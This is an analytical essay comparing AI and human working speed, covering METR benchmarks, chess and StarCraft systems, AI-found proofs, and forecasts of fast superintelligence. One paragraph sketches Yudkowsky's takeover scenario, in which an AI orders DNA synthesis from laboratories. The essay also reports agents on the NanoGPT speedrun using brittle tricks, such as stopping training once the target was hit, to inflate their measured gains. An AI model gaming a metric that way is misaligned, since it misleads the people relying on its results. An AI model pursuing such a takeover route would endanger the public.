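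METR's "several times faster" and Wang and colleagues' factor of 8.5 both apply only to successful work. An agent tends to complete the tasks that suit it, such as those it can solve by writing a program, and it is probably also fastest on these. A speed ratio measured on spreadsheet cleanup can't be applied to reading photographed bills, where the agent may never produce a correct answer.

Failed attempts also take time. Suppose a person needs 85 minutes for a task, and an agent needs 10 but succeeds on only half its attempts. When it succeeds, it is 8.5 times as fast as the person. But if someone has to spend 20 minutes checking each result and then do the failed tasks by hand, the average time per task is 10 + 20 + 0.5 × 85, or 72.5 minutes. The person working with the agent is then about 1.17 times as fast as the person working alone.

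Counting only successful attempts can also make people look faster than they are. Suppose three engineers attempt a task, and one solves it in two hours while the other two each give up after eight. METR's method would record two hours, although the three engineers worked 18 hours in total to produce one solution. An agent that solves the task in an hour would look twice as fast as a person, but an employer who didn't know which engineer would succeed might have had to pay for far more than two hours of work.

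The table sets out what the main ratios include.

| Comparison | AI speed relative to people | What the ratio includes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on GDPval | 90× | The model's running time, whether or not the work was good |
| GPT-5.2 on GDPval | more than 11× | The same |
| Agents and freelancers | 8.5× | The whole job, but only where both succeeded |
| GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0 | about 6× | The whole job, including partly finished tasks |
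| GPT-5 on GDPval with review | 1.12× to 1.39× | Running time, an expert's review and any repeated work |

The ratios of 90 and 8.5 are compatible because they come from different models doing different work, and only the lower one excludes failures. GPT-5.2's result shows that the same tasks can produce ratios near either figure, depending on how long the model spends on them. The higher ratio is a fair guide to how soon a first draft will be ready. The last row of the table is a better guide to when the finished work will be ready, although GPT-5 is now an old model and the figure for a current one would be higher.

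### Small and large budgets

All these comparisons concern jobs with a natural end. Other work, such as making a program run faster, can continue indefinitely, and whether people or AI systems do better may depend on the time allowed. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from 2024, AI agents did better than people when time was short, but people overtook them as the hours increased.

METR (2026) explains this pattern with an "apple-picking model". If agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, they are like pickers who can reach only the lower branches. Such pickers may fill one basket quickly but can't fill a second from the same tree. People start more slowly but keep finding improvements. An agent's early speed is therefore a poor guide to how much it will achieve in a month.

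METR uses a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the amount of money with which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the person only when spending is below that amount.

METR estimated how much work it takes to speed up AI training using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. Two of the most active contestants recalled spending around 140 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates of the work behind the other records and calculated that each 1% of speedup took about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

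Six AI models then tried to improve on a record of 85.56 seconds from March 2026. METR spent up to $10,000 on each run over five days, most of it on chips for the agents' experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the largest speedup, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%.

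METR estimates that a person would need about 24 hours of work to achieve a 1.5% speedup. The agents therefore had no obvious time advantage, unless Opus 4.8 found most of its improvements early in its five days.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
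| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Because the agents' progress soon levelled off, the horizon mostly reflects what it would cost people to make the same small, fixed gain. The highest figure in the table is more than METR spent on any run. METR thinks it probably underestimated the human cost, since it left out background reading and conversations between contestants. If so, the true horizons are longer. But the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest came from brittle tricks, such as stopping the training as soon as it reached the target. He described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", though he liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the program that loads the training data.

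METR concluded that AI agents working alone had contributed little to a contest that people had put about $250,000 worth of effort into. However, The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which came out after the models it tested.

A later test suggests that these models and their successors have changed how AI compares with people. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 24 human experts and 20 AI models eight research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each attempt could use 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and last up to 120 hours. The experts and the models only decided which experiments to run and how to interpret the results. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote all the code for both, so fast coding gave neither side an advantage.

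On average, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best expert on each task. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that it used experiments 2.3 times as efficiently, so it would need about 17 hours on the chip to match what the expert achieved in 40. The 95% range for this estimate is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

This reverses the old pattern, because the model was still ahead at the end of a large budget. METR had anticipated that agents might be better value at every budget, in which case the two curves never cross and there is no expenditure horizon to measure. The models have also become better at using long budgets. After 30 hours on the chip, 21% of GPT-5's attempts were still improving, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's.

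The TasteVal tasks suit AI because each has a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, although the experts had been able to see their scores. None of the 540 final submissions sampled from the models contained a component new to the research literature. The figure of 2.3 covers only the hours when the chip was busy, not the time the model and the expert spent deciding what to try next, so it is not a ratio of working speeds.

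## Games, contests and mathematics under unequal resources

TasteVal gave experts and models the same number of hours on the same chip. Most contests between people and machines give both sides the same time on the clock but let the machine use any amount of hardware, so the machine can win through better thinking, more computing or both.

### Deep Blue's hardware

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ over six games. Each side had about three minutes per move on average. IBM said the machine could examine 200 million positions per second and estimated Kasparov's rate at about three. At those rates, Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions per move and Kasparov 540, a ratio of about 67 million to one. Deep Blue won by only one point, so Kasparov must have been far better at choosing which positions to consider.

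Deep Blue would probably have lost to Kasparov without its supercomputer. A participant in the online discussion of *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* recalls that chess programs on commercial hardware had Elo ratings of only 2,400 to 2,500 at the time. Kasparov was rated about 2,800, and a player rated 300 to 400 points below an opponent can expect to score only 9% to 15% of the available points. The participant adds that ordinary computers could match the top players if given orders of magnitude more time. A program given a hundred times as long would have taken five hours per move.

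He offered this as a counterexample to the idea that AI is far faster than people at any task it can do. Another participant limited the idea to systems that learn, which excludes Deep Blue because people wrote its rules by hand. He couldn't think of a learning system that was better than people but slower. He noted that chess and Go programs are now superhuman at every time limit, except perhaps in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move.

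### AlphaStar's speed limits

Speed matters more in StarCraft II, a computer game in which players build bases and command armies without taking turns. A machine could win just by giving orders faster than any human can. DeepMind wanted its AlphaStar system to win by strategy, so the company limited the system's speed.

In January 2019, DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for Komincz, and responded to what it saw in about 350 milliseconds on average.

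Players objected that the average hid short bursts. DeepMind had capped AlphaStar at 50 actions in any five seconds, or 600 per minute, with lower caps over longer periods. But AlphaStar could use all 50 within two seconds, a rate of 1,500 per minute. It never misclicked, whereas people's totals include many redundant clicks. AlphaStar could also see everything visible on the map at once, while a person sees one section at a time. Komincz later beat a version that had to move a camera around the map, but that version had trained for only a week, so the loss doesn't show how much the wider view had helped.

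DeepMind tightened the limits for the version it described in *Nature* that October. This version used a camera view and could take at most 22 different actions in any five seconds. It needed about 110 milliseconds to act on what it saw. It also had to decide in advance when to look again, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could react late to unexpected events. It still ranked above 99.8% of active players, and Wünsch said that playing against it felt fair.

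Even with these limits, AlphaStar's actions weren't equivalent to a person's. A single AlphaStar action could select some units, give them an order and choose a target, which the game counts as up to three actions. The cap of 22 therefore allowed as many as 792 actions per minute by the game's count. AlphaStar could also select any group of its units anywhere on the map, while people have less flexibility in selecting units. DeepMind acknowledged that AlphaStar's actions were hard to compare with a person's.

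The best evidence that AlphaStar didn't depend on speed alone comes from DeepMind's experiments with different speed limits. Stricter limits made the system weaker, but looser ones did too, possibly because it learned fast fighting at the expense of strategy. DeepMind didn't limit the system's precision in the same way, so the experiments don't show how much precision contributed. The limits also didn't restrict practice, and each agent in the January version played up to 200 years' worth of games in 14 days of training.

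### Programming and mathematics contests

At the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, the leading university programming contest, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. OpenAI said its system kept to the teams' five-hour limit. It solved 11 problems on the first attempt and the hardest on the ninth.

OpenAI did not say how much computing power it used. A human team has three members who share one computer, so it can spend at most 15 person-hours and type one program at a time. Within the five-hour limit, a model generating 70 tokens per second would write about 1.3 million tokens, and a hundred copies would write 126 million. The result shows that the system could solve the problems in five hours, but not how much of that speed came from working on many of them at once.

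Students at the International Mathematical Olympiad sit two papers, each with three problems and, according to Scientific American, a limit of four and a half hours. In 2024, DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard but took up to three days on some problems. In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores for their systems, according to AFP. NDTV reported that seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores. The contest can't rank entrants who all have full marks, and scores don't show how many copies of a model worked on each problem.

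Developers have sometimes described how they use extra computing on harder problems. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* quotes the prompt behind one of OpenAI's 2026 proofs, which instructed the model to use up to 64 agents in parallel and to spend at least eight hours on the problem before giving up. That allows 512 agent-hours in eight hours, compared with nine hours for a student at the Olympiad. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland said most of the prompt was meant to make the model put in enough effort.

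### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

Research problems have no time limit, so the solver decides how much effort to make. The largest effort for which a company has published detailed figures concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether the speed of an initially smooth flow can grow without bound in a finite time. This question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

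OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that an internal model proved that this can happen, even when a fluid starts at rest and the force on it is smooth. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first one started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step.

In the Navier–Stokes effort, about 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that found the proof. The effort used roughly 130 billion output tokens, and the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages. Spread evenly over 88 hours, that is about 410,000 tokens per second in total but only 41 per agent, which is slower than an ordinary commercial service. A single agent writing at that rate would have needed a hundred years to produce as much text. The speed therefore came from running many agents in parallel.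 It isn't clear that one agent could have found the proof even in a century, or that all 10,000 were necessary.

OpenAI's staff also guided the work:

- They gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof that flows stay smooth and others for a disproof.
- Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution.
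- They switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the effort.
- They used OpenAI's Codex software to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that succeeded had received such guidance.

These interventions may have saved a great deal of computing, since 100 agents working for 50 hours use less than 1% as many agent-hours as 10,000 working for 88. The agents also built on earlier human research, which the 88 hours do not include. Quanta Magazine reports that they relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had also relied heavily on that strategy when they used several companies' models to solve closely related problems. OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about Buckmaster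 and Alpöge's work.

Estimates of the cost vary by a factor of two or three. OpenAI executives put it in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which implies $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) estimates $2.7 million and about 6.5 × 10²³ floating-point operations.

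If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate, one brain would take about 21 years to do that much computing, which is less than a single career. OpenAI did it in less than four days. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's plausible range, the brain would need only about 75 days.

The estimated speed advantage is even larger for the Lean version. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, John D. Cook (2026) starts from a 2005 estimate that a person takes 40 hours to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook, and guesses that a page of research takes 20 times as long. OpenAI's 166-page paper would then need 40 × 20 × 166 = 132,800 person-hours, about 7,800 times the 17 hours that the machine took, but this ratio compares labour with elapsed time. A hundred people working 40-hour weeks could finish in about 33 weeks if the work could be divided evenly,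 and the ratio of elapsed times would then be about 330.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. This gives the tightest possible control over how the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Anthropic's Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean across 175,187 files. The next day, after volunteers had checked it with several independent programs, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

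The table compares what is public about the resources behind this proof and OpenAI's.

| | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find the proof | 88 hours | about six weeks, including the Lean version |
| Time to write and check the Lean version | 17 hours | not given separately |
| Agents at once | about 10,000 | not disclosed |
| Output tokens | about 130 billion | not disclosed |
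| Cost | "millions of dollars" | not disclosed |
| Known human guidance | choosing versions, moving agents, sharing ideas | choosing the mathematical approach |

The six weeks come from a timeline in Alpöge's announcement that runs from 6 October to 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the timeline starts with a result announced by OpenAI. The proof therefore also drew on work by another company's AI and by earlier mathematicians.

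The length of the code alone is weak evidence of enormous computing power. If each of the 17 million lines averages 15 tokens, the code contains about 255 million tokens, which one copy of a model writing 70 tokens per second could produce in six weeks. It is unknown how much computing power Claude used on work it discarded. Claude had already written code faster on another project. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that the mathematician Andrew Wiles found in the 1990s. At that pace, 17 million lines would take about two weeks.

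Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a pseudonymous blog post, argues that the discarded work must have been huge. The blogger had spent $1,300 on AI subscriptions and extra usage for a much smaller result. It took more than two weeks of computing, and he expected the Lean version to take at least another month. As an outsider, he guesses that Alpöge used at least a thousand times as much computation, which would cost about $1.3 million at the same rate.

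A finished proof can leave out much of the work behind it. In August, an unreleased Claude model tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on the critical line, up from 41.6%. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model tried 650 ideas that didn't work before it coordinated about 60 subagents. It generated 31 million tokens, about 1/4,200 as many as OpenAI's agents used on Navier–Stokes.

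Alpöge's expertise seems to have mattered a great deal. He says he guided Claude to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and that he found the right counterpart to that setting in the full problem. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied the decisive steps. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says the proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of its human guide. Nobody has tested whether Claude could have found the approach alone, or how long Alpöge would have needed without it.

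Checking the proof was much quicker than understanding it. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge has not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and that a draft in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein confirmed the code on his university's servers within a day. He also began a guide for human readers, which he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) as 265 pages long and still incomplete. In office work, expert review took up most of the time that AI saved. A Lean proof removes the delay of review if people only need to know that a theorem is true, but not if they want to use the ideas behind it.

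### What a proof costs

Most of the year's proofs seem to have been far cheaper than the one for Navier–Stokes. Binder estimates that AI systems used an average of $110 of computing per problem to solve the nine problems for which he found data, and $940 per solution to formalise 49 solutions in Lean. He assumes that a mathematician would need at least as much effort to solve one problem as a typical paper takes, about 0.37 years of full-time research. By his count, AI helped settle 32 of the 100 most-studied open problems in six months, more than mathematicians had settled between 1992 and 2025.

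Binder calls his estimates highly uncertain because the companies don't release the necessary data. They also leave out failures. In August, OpenAI said that it had spent less than $2,000 on each of ten new results, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent as much on without success. At $2,000 per problem, each of the ten successes would have cost $4,000 if OpenAI had tried 20 problems, and $200,000 if it had tried 1,000.

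More resources can decide a result, as they did for Deep Blue, and in chess people could measure the effect by running programs on ordinary computers. The equivalent test for Navier–Stokes would be to run 100 agents instead of 10,000, with the same model and prompts, and see whether they still found a proof and how much longer they took. For the Riemann hypothesis, the original number of agents is unknown. Until the companies publish such tests, or at least the full record of attempts, nobody outside them can tell how much of either proof came from greater mathematical ability and how much from more computing power.

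## Forecasts of what faster thinking would achieve

Each of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents wrote no faster than an ordinary commercial model, so the effort's speed came from the number of agents. In many forecasts of superhuman AI, each mind also thinks far faster than a person. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls such a mind a speed superintelligence, a system that "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". Its ideas could all be ones that a person could reach with enough time. Bostrom distinguishes it from a collective superintelligence, which combines many minds, and a quality superintelligence, which thinks better.

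Bostrom suggests that a mind running 10,000 times as fast as a brain could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and that one running a million times as fast could do a millennium of intellectual work in a day. To the slower mind, a cup's 0.4-second fall from a table would seem to last more than an hour, and a next-day reply to an email would seem to take 27 years. How much such a mind could achieve depends on how much of its work it can do by thinking alone.

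### Returns to speed

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much an AI would gain by investing its work in faster hardware, more hardware or better algorithms. He treats time as an economic resource that allows events to happen one after another, and calls it "serial causal depth". Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, because the later invention needed the earlier one. In his view, serial causal depth is the main difference between the eleventh century and the twenty-first. A mind that thinks faster fits more dependent steps into a year, which adding people can't achieve.

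Yudkowsky compares the number of sequential steps in a conversation with the number in a computation. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, the conversation would contain about 10¹² remarks. A 2013 processor could complete about 10¹⁴ sequential steps in a day. He admits that a processor step, such as a multiplication, is much simpler than a remark.

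Faster thinking would help some fields more than others. Mathematicians are limited almost entirely by how fast they think, whereas particle physicists wait for accelerators. Yudkowsky expects that thinking twice as fast would help astronomers little, because they would still have to wait for telescope time. He argues that if a laboratory closes at night, its staff must be the limit, because its instruments stand idle while they sleep. Since most laboratories close at night, he infers that thinking speed limits most research. This test is rough, because cell cultures keep growing and long experiments keep running after the staff go home.

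Despite this, Yudkowsky doubted that faster hardware would be a main cause of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself ever faster. Chips had gained little serial speed since 2004, and he expected better algorithms to matter more. He also thought that the first advanced AI would probably take far more sequential steps per thought than necessary. Removing the unnecessary steps could then make it much faster on the same chips.

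### Three forecasts with numbers

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt forecast the abilities of "GPT2030", a hypothetical language model from 2030. He took the speed of human thought to be 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute. GPT-4 wrote at almost exactly that rate in April 2023. His median forecast for GPT2030 was five times human speed, with an interquartile range of 0.5 to 20 times, and he thought a company could raise this to 125 times at a higher cost per token. He based the median on judgement. He expected models to grow, which would slow them down, but he also expected hardware and software to improve, and he saw little practical benefit beyond five times human speed.

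For the number of copies, Steinhardt started from the computing power that a company needs to train a model, which it can afterwards use to run the model. He calculated the figure for GPT-3 and scaled it up:

1. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, and one forward pass takes 3.5 × 10¹¹. The training budget would therefore pay for about 9 × 10¹¹ passes.
2. At 500 tokens a minute, this is about 3,400 years of continuous human thought.
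3. He expected a training run in 2030 to use about 33,000 times as much computation. Developers get the best results by increasing model size and training data together, so the number of passes that the budget can buy grows only with the square root, or about 180-fold.
4. GPT-3 was about four times larger than ideal for its budget, which adds another factor of four and brings the total to about 2.5 million years.
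5. He lowered this to 1.8 million years, with a range of 0.4 to 10 million, mainly because developers might run short of text.

If the training run lasted 1.2 years, the same chips could run 1.5 million copies of the model at human speed. Because the copies can run around the clock, each would work 4.4 times as many hours a year as a person who works 2,000.

Steinhardt's speed forecast already looks cautious in late 2026. A typical leading model generates about 70 tokens a second, eight times his estimate of the human rate, and GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultrafast mode reaches 90 times that estimate. He also expected GPT2030 to be better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems. In November 2026, four years before his forecast date, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude had found with a mathematician's guidance. Steinhardt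 warned against picturing GPT2030 as a "sped-up human", because it would fail at some things that people find easy.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave larger numbers in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Like Steinhardt, he estimated the number of copies by assuming they would run on the hardware used for training, and he used the cluster size he expected by about 2027. By text speed alone, the models of late 2026 fall between just below his range and near the top of it. They are slower on whole jobs. Agents completed the freelancers' tasks about 8.5 times as fast, and an expert who reviewed GPT-5's work gained at most 39% in speed.

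*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes an imaginary leading AI company. In March 2027 the company runs 200,000 copies of a model, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. By September it has 300,000 copies of a better model, each thinking at about 50 times human speed. Kokotajlo's team projected the company's supply of chips, estimated the share that would run AI researchers, and divided that share between running more copies and running them faster.

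| Forecast | Date | Speed relative to a person | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 2030 | 5× (0.5× to 20×) | 300,000, equal to 1.5 million at human speed |
| Amodei | about 2027 | 10× to 100× | millions |
| *AI 2027* | March 2027 | 30× | 200,000, equal to 50,000 top programmers |
| *AI 2027* | September 2027 | 50× | 300,000 |

The numbers in the table describe thinking, and forecasters expected progress to speed up much less than multiplying those numbers would suggest. In *AI 2027*, the 200,000 copies make algorithms improve only four times as fast, because programming is one part of research. Amodei expected millions of minds, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, to make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, a speedup of about ten times.

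### Counting the copies

All these counts rest on one division:

number of copies = total tokens per second ÷ tokens per second that one worker uses

By Sharma's figures, a large data-centre site in late 2026 can sustain about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. If it ran a model that uses a trillion weights for every token, at two operations per weight, it would generate about 450 million tokens a second. Steinhardt's human worker uses 8.3 tokens a second, so the site could run the equivalent of 54 million workers. At the ordinary speed of 70 tokens a second, the same output would come from about 6.4 million copies of the model, which makes Amodei's "millions" arithmetically plausible for a single site. The true number would be lower, because chips wait for memory more when generating text than in most other AI work.

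The estimate of 54 million workers is inversely proportional to the number of tokens one worker is assumed to use, which is very uncertain. Steinhardt's figure of 380 words a minute counts thought in abbreviated phrases. The study he took it from also expanded these phrases into full sentences, which gave about 4,200 words a minute. At that rate, the estimate falls to about 5 million workers. An agent may also need many more tokens than a person for the same job. The unreleased Claude model used 31 million tokens in a failed attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August, three months before the successful proof. At Steinhardt's rate, that equals 43 days of non-stop human thinking.

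Sharma's central estimate is that the site has the computing power of only about 92,000 brains. The count of workers is almost 600 times higher because a model uses far less computation to generate a second's worth of text than the brain is thought to perform in a second. Generating text at the speed of thought is different from doing a person's work, so the site could not necessarily replace 54 million people. Shiller points out that digital workers are also hard to count, because software can move between machines and operators can clone it or split it into diverging versions. Counting the total work avoids having to decide what counts as a separate individual.

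### Many slow copies or fewer fast ones

A company can run many slow copies of a model or fewer fast ones on the same hardware, but the fast copies do less work in total because the chips process fewer texts each time they read the model's weights. In the example from *How To Scale Your Model*, each token took nearly five times as much hardware time when the chips processed one text at a time instead of 240.

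Splitting a model over more chips similarly reduces total output, because the chips spend more of their time exchanging results. Steinhardt estimated that a company could make a model *k*² times as fast by accepting a *k*-fold loss of total output. With *k* = 5, a model running at 5 times human speed would run at 125 times human speed, and the hardware would produce a fifth as much output. The table applies this rule to the hardware he forecast for 2030.

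| Speed of each copy | Copies at once | Work per year, in years of human thought |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| 5× | 300,000 | 1.5 million |
| 125× | 2,400 | 300,000 |

Steinhardt wrote that 360,000 copies could run at 125 times human speed. By his own rule, that number would take 150 times as much hardware as the training run, so 2,400 copies is the figure that fits his other estimates.

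The rule also seems too optimistic for GPUs. Steinhardt calculated that a company could divide GPT-3 among 576 chips and run it about 30 times as fast as on 8. In Epoch AI's model, which includes communication delays between chips, GPT-3 runs fastest on 42 H100s, and only about twice as fast as on 8. Cerebras needed a different type of chip to reach 750 tokens a second with a leading model. Anthropic charges six times as much for a mode that is 2.5 times as fast, while Steinhardt's rule implies that this speedup would raise costs by about 60%. Part of that difference may be profit.

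Fast copies are still useful for work in which each step depends on the last. If a problem takes 125 years of sequential thought, a single copy at 125 times human speed would finish in a year, while 1.5 million copies at human speed would still need 125 years. Yudkowsky thinks much of science is like this. He judges that science progressed not much more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although the number of scientists had grown vastly, and concludes that an extra decade is worth much more than extra people.

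Yudkowsky also cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a "World Team" over the internet. More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best individual members but still lost. Yudkowsky notes that Kasparov was reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the evidence. The game is also an imperfect guide to AI, because every copy of a model starts with the same skills, while people can't copy a grandmaster's. AI copies might do better than human scientists if human science scales badly because of slow training and bureaucracy, but they would face the same limit if the cause is that discoveries depend on one another.

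### What the slow steps allow

Thinking is only part of most projects. Amdahl's law, introduced earlier for computer processors, also shows how much an entire project gains when only some of its work becomes faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time that faster thinking affects, and *s* is how many times faster the thinking becomes. Suppose a project takes ten months, nine of thinking and one of waiting for a laboratory. If thinking becomes 100 times as fast, the nine months shrink to less than three days, but the month of waiting remains, so the project finishes 9.2 times as fast. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* derives a thinking speed 10,000 times as fast from transistors. At that speed the nine months shrink to 39 minutes, but the overall speed-up is still just under 10.

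| Share of the time that is thinking | Thinking 10× as fast | 100× | 10,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.99 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 909 |

Once thinking is very fast, the share of a project's time spent thinking matters more than further increases in speed. A project that is 99% thinking gains more from a 100-fold speed-up in thinking than a project that is 90% thinking gains from a 10,000-fold one. The very large speed-ups in forecasts therefore matter mainly in fields such as mathematics, where thinking takes up nearly all the time.

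Even an advantage limited to a factor of ten would be large. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* argues that human groups have often come to dominate others through fairly small advantages in science, technology or planning. A fast mind could still be harmful and important even if bottlenecks kept it from transforming the world overnight.

### Can faster thinkers shorten the slow steps?

Amdahl's law treats the month of waiting as fixed, but a clever researcher would try to shorten it. Yudkowsky argues that people have had little reason to build instruments much faster than the minds using them. If instruments became the main delay, people would shift money and effort to improving them. Cutting the month to two weeks would raise the maximum speed-up from 10 times to about 20 times.

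He also answers this argument by pointing out that new instruments take much longer to build than new software. In his scenario for a rapid takeover, an AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories that return the finished molecules within 72 hours. To a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, each delivery would seem to take 82 years. Such a mind could check its plans thoroughly while it waited, but it couldn't learn the result any sooner.

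Yudkowsky replied that people underestimate how much can be learned from existing data. He compared a fast AI to a civilisation locked in a box with a slow internet connection. Such a civilisation would analyse all its evidence and choose each experiment very carefully. For example, if an AI could predict the shape of proteins by thought alone, he expected molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines built atom by atom, to follow very soon.

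DeepMind's AlphaFold provides a partial test of this example. By 2020 it could accurately predict the shapes of most single proteins, but molecular nanotechnology has not followed. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because AlphaFold is a specialised program and he had in mind an AI that could also plan what to do with the predictions. But AlphaFold could make its predictions quickly only after learning from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had spent decades working out.

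In AI research, the scarce resource for experiments is computing power. A researcher who has ten times as many ideas still needs chips to test them, and new chip factories take years to build. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which progress in software is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by computing power for experiments to the power 0.45. If computing power stays the same, the formula gives these results:

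- 10 times as much labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast.
- 100 times as much makes it 13 times as fast.
- 10,000 times as much makes it 158 times as fast.

Unlike Amdahl's law, the formula has no upper limit, because it assumes that researchers can always replace some experiments with more thought. They can do so to some extent, by choosing better tests and stopping hopeless ones early. But nobody has observed research with 10,000 times the labour and no additional computing power, so the third result is an extrapolation far beyond any evidence. Amdahl's law probably fits better for unavoidable waits, such as finding out whether patients are alive after five years.

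### Acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence about a real organisation comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that benchmark progress in the past year appeared to equal that of the previous two years.

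METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

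METR guesses that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training is not the cause. Outsiders can't check this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

If METR is right, the individual researchers must have gained much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

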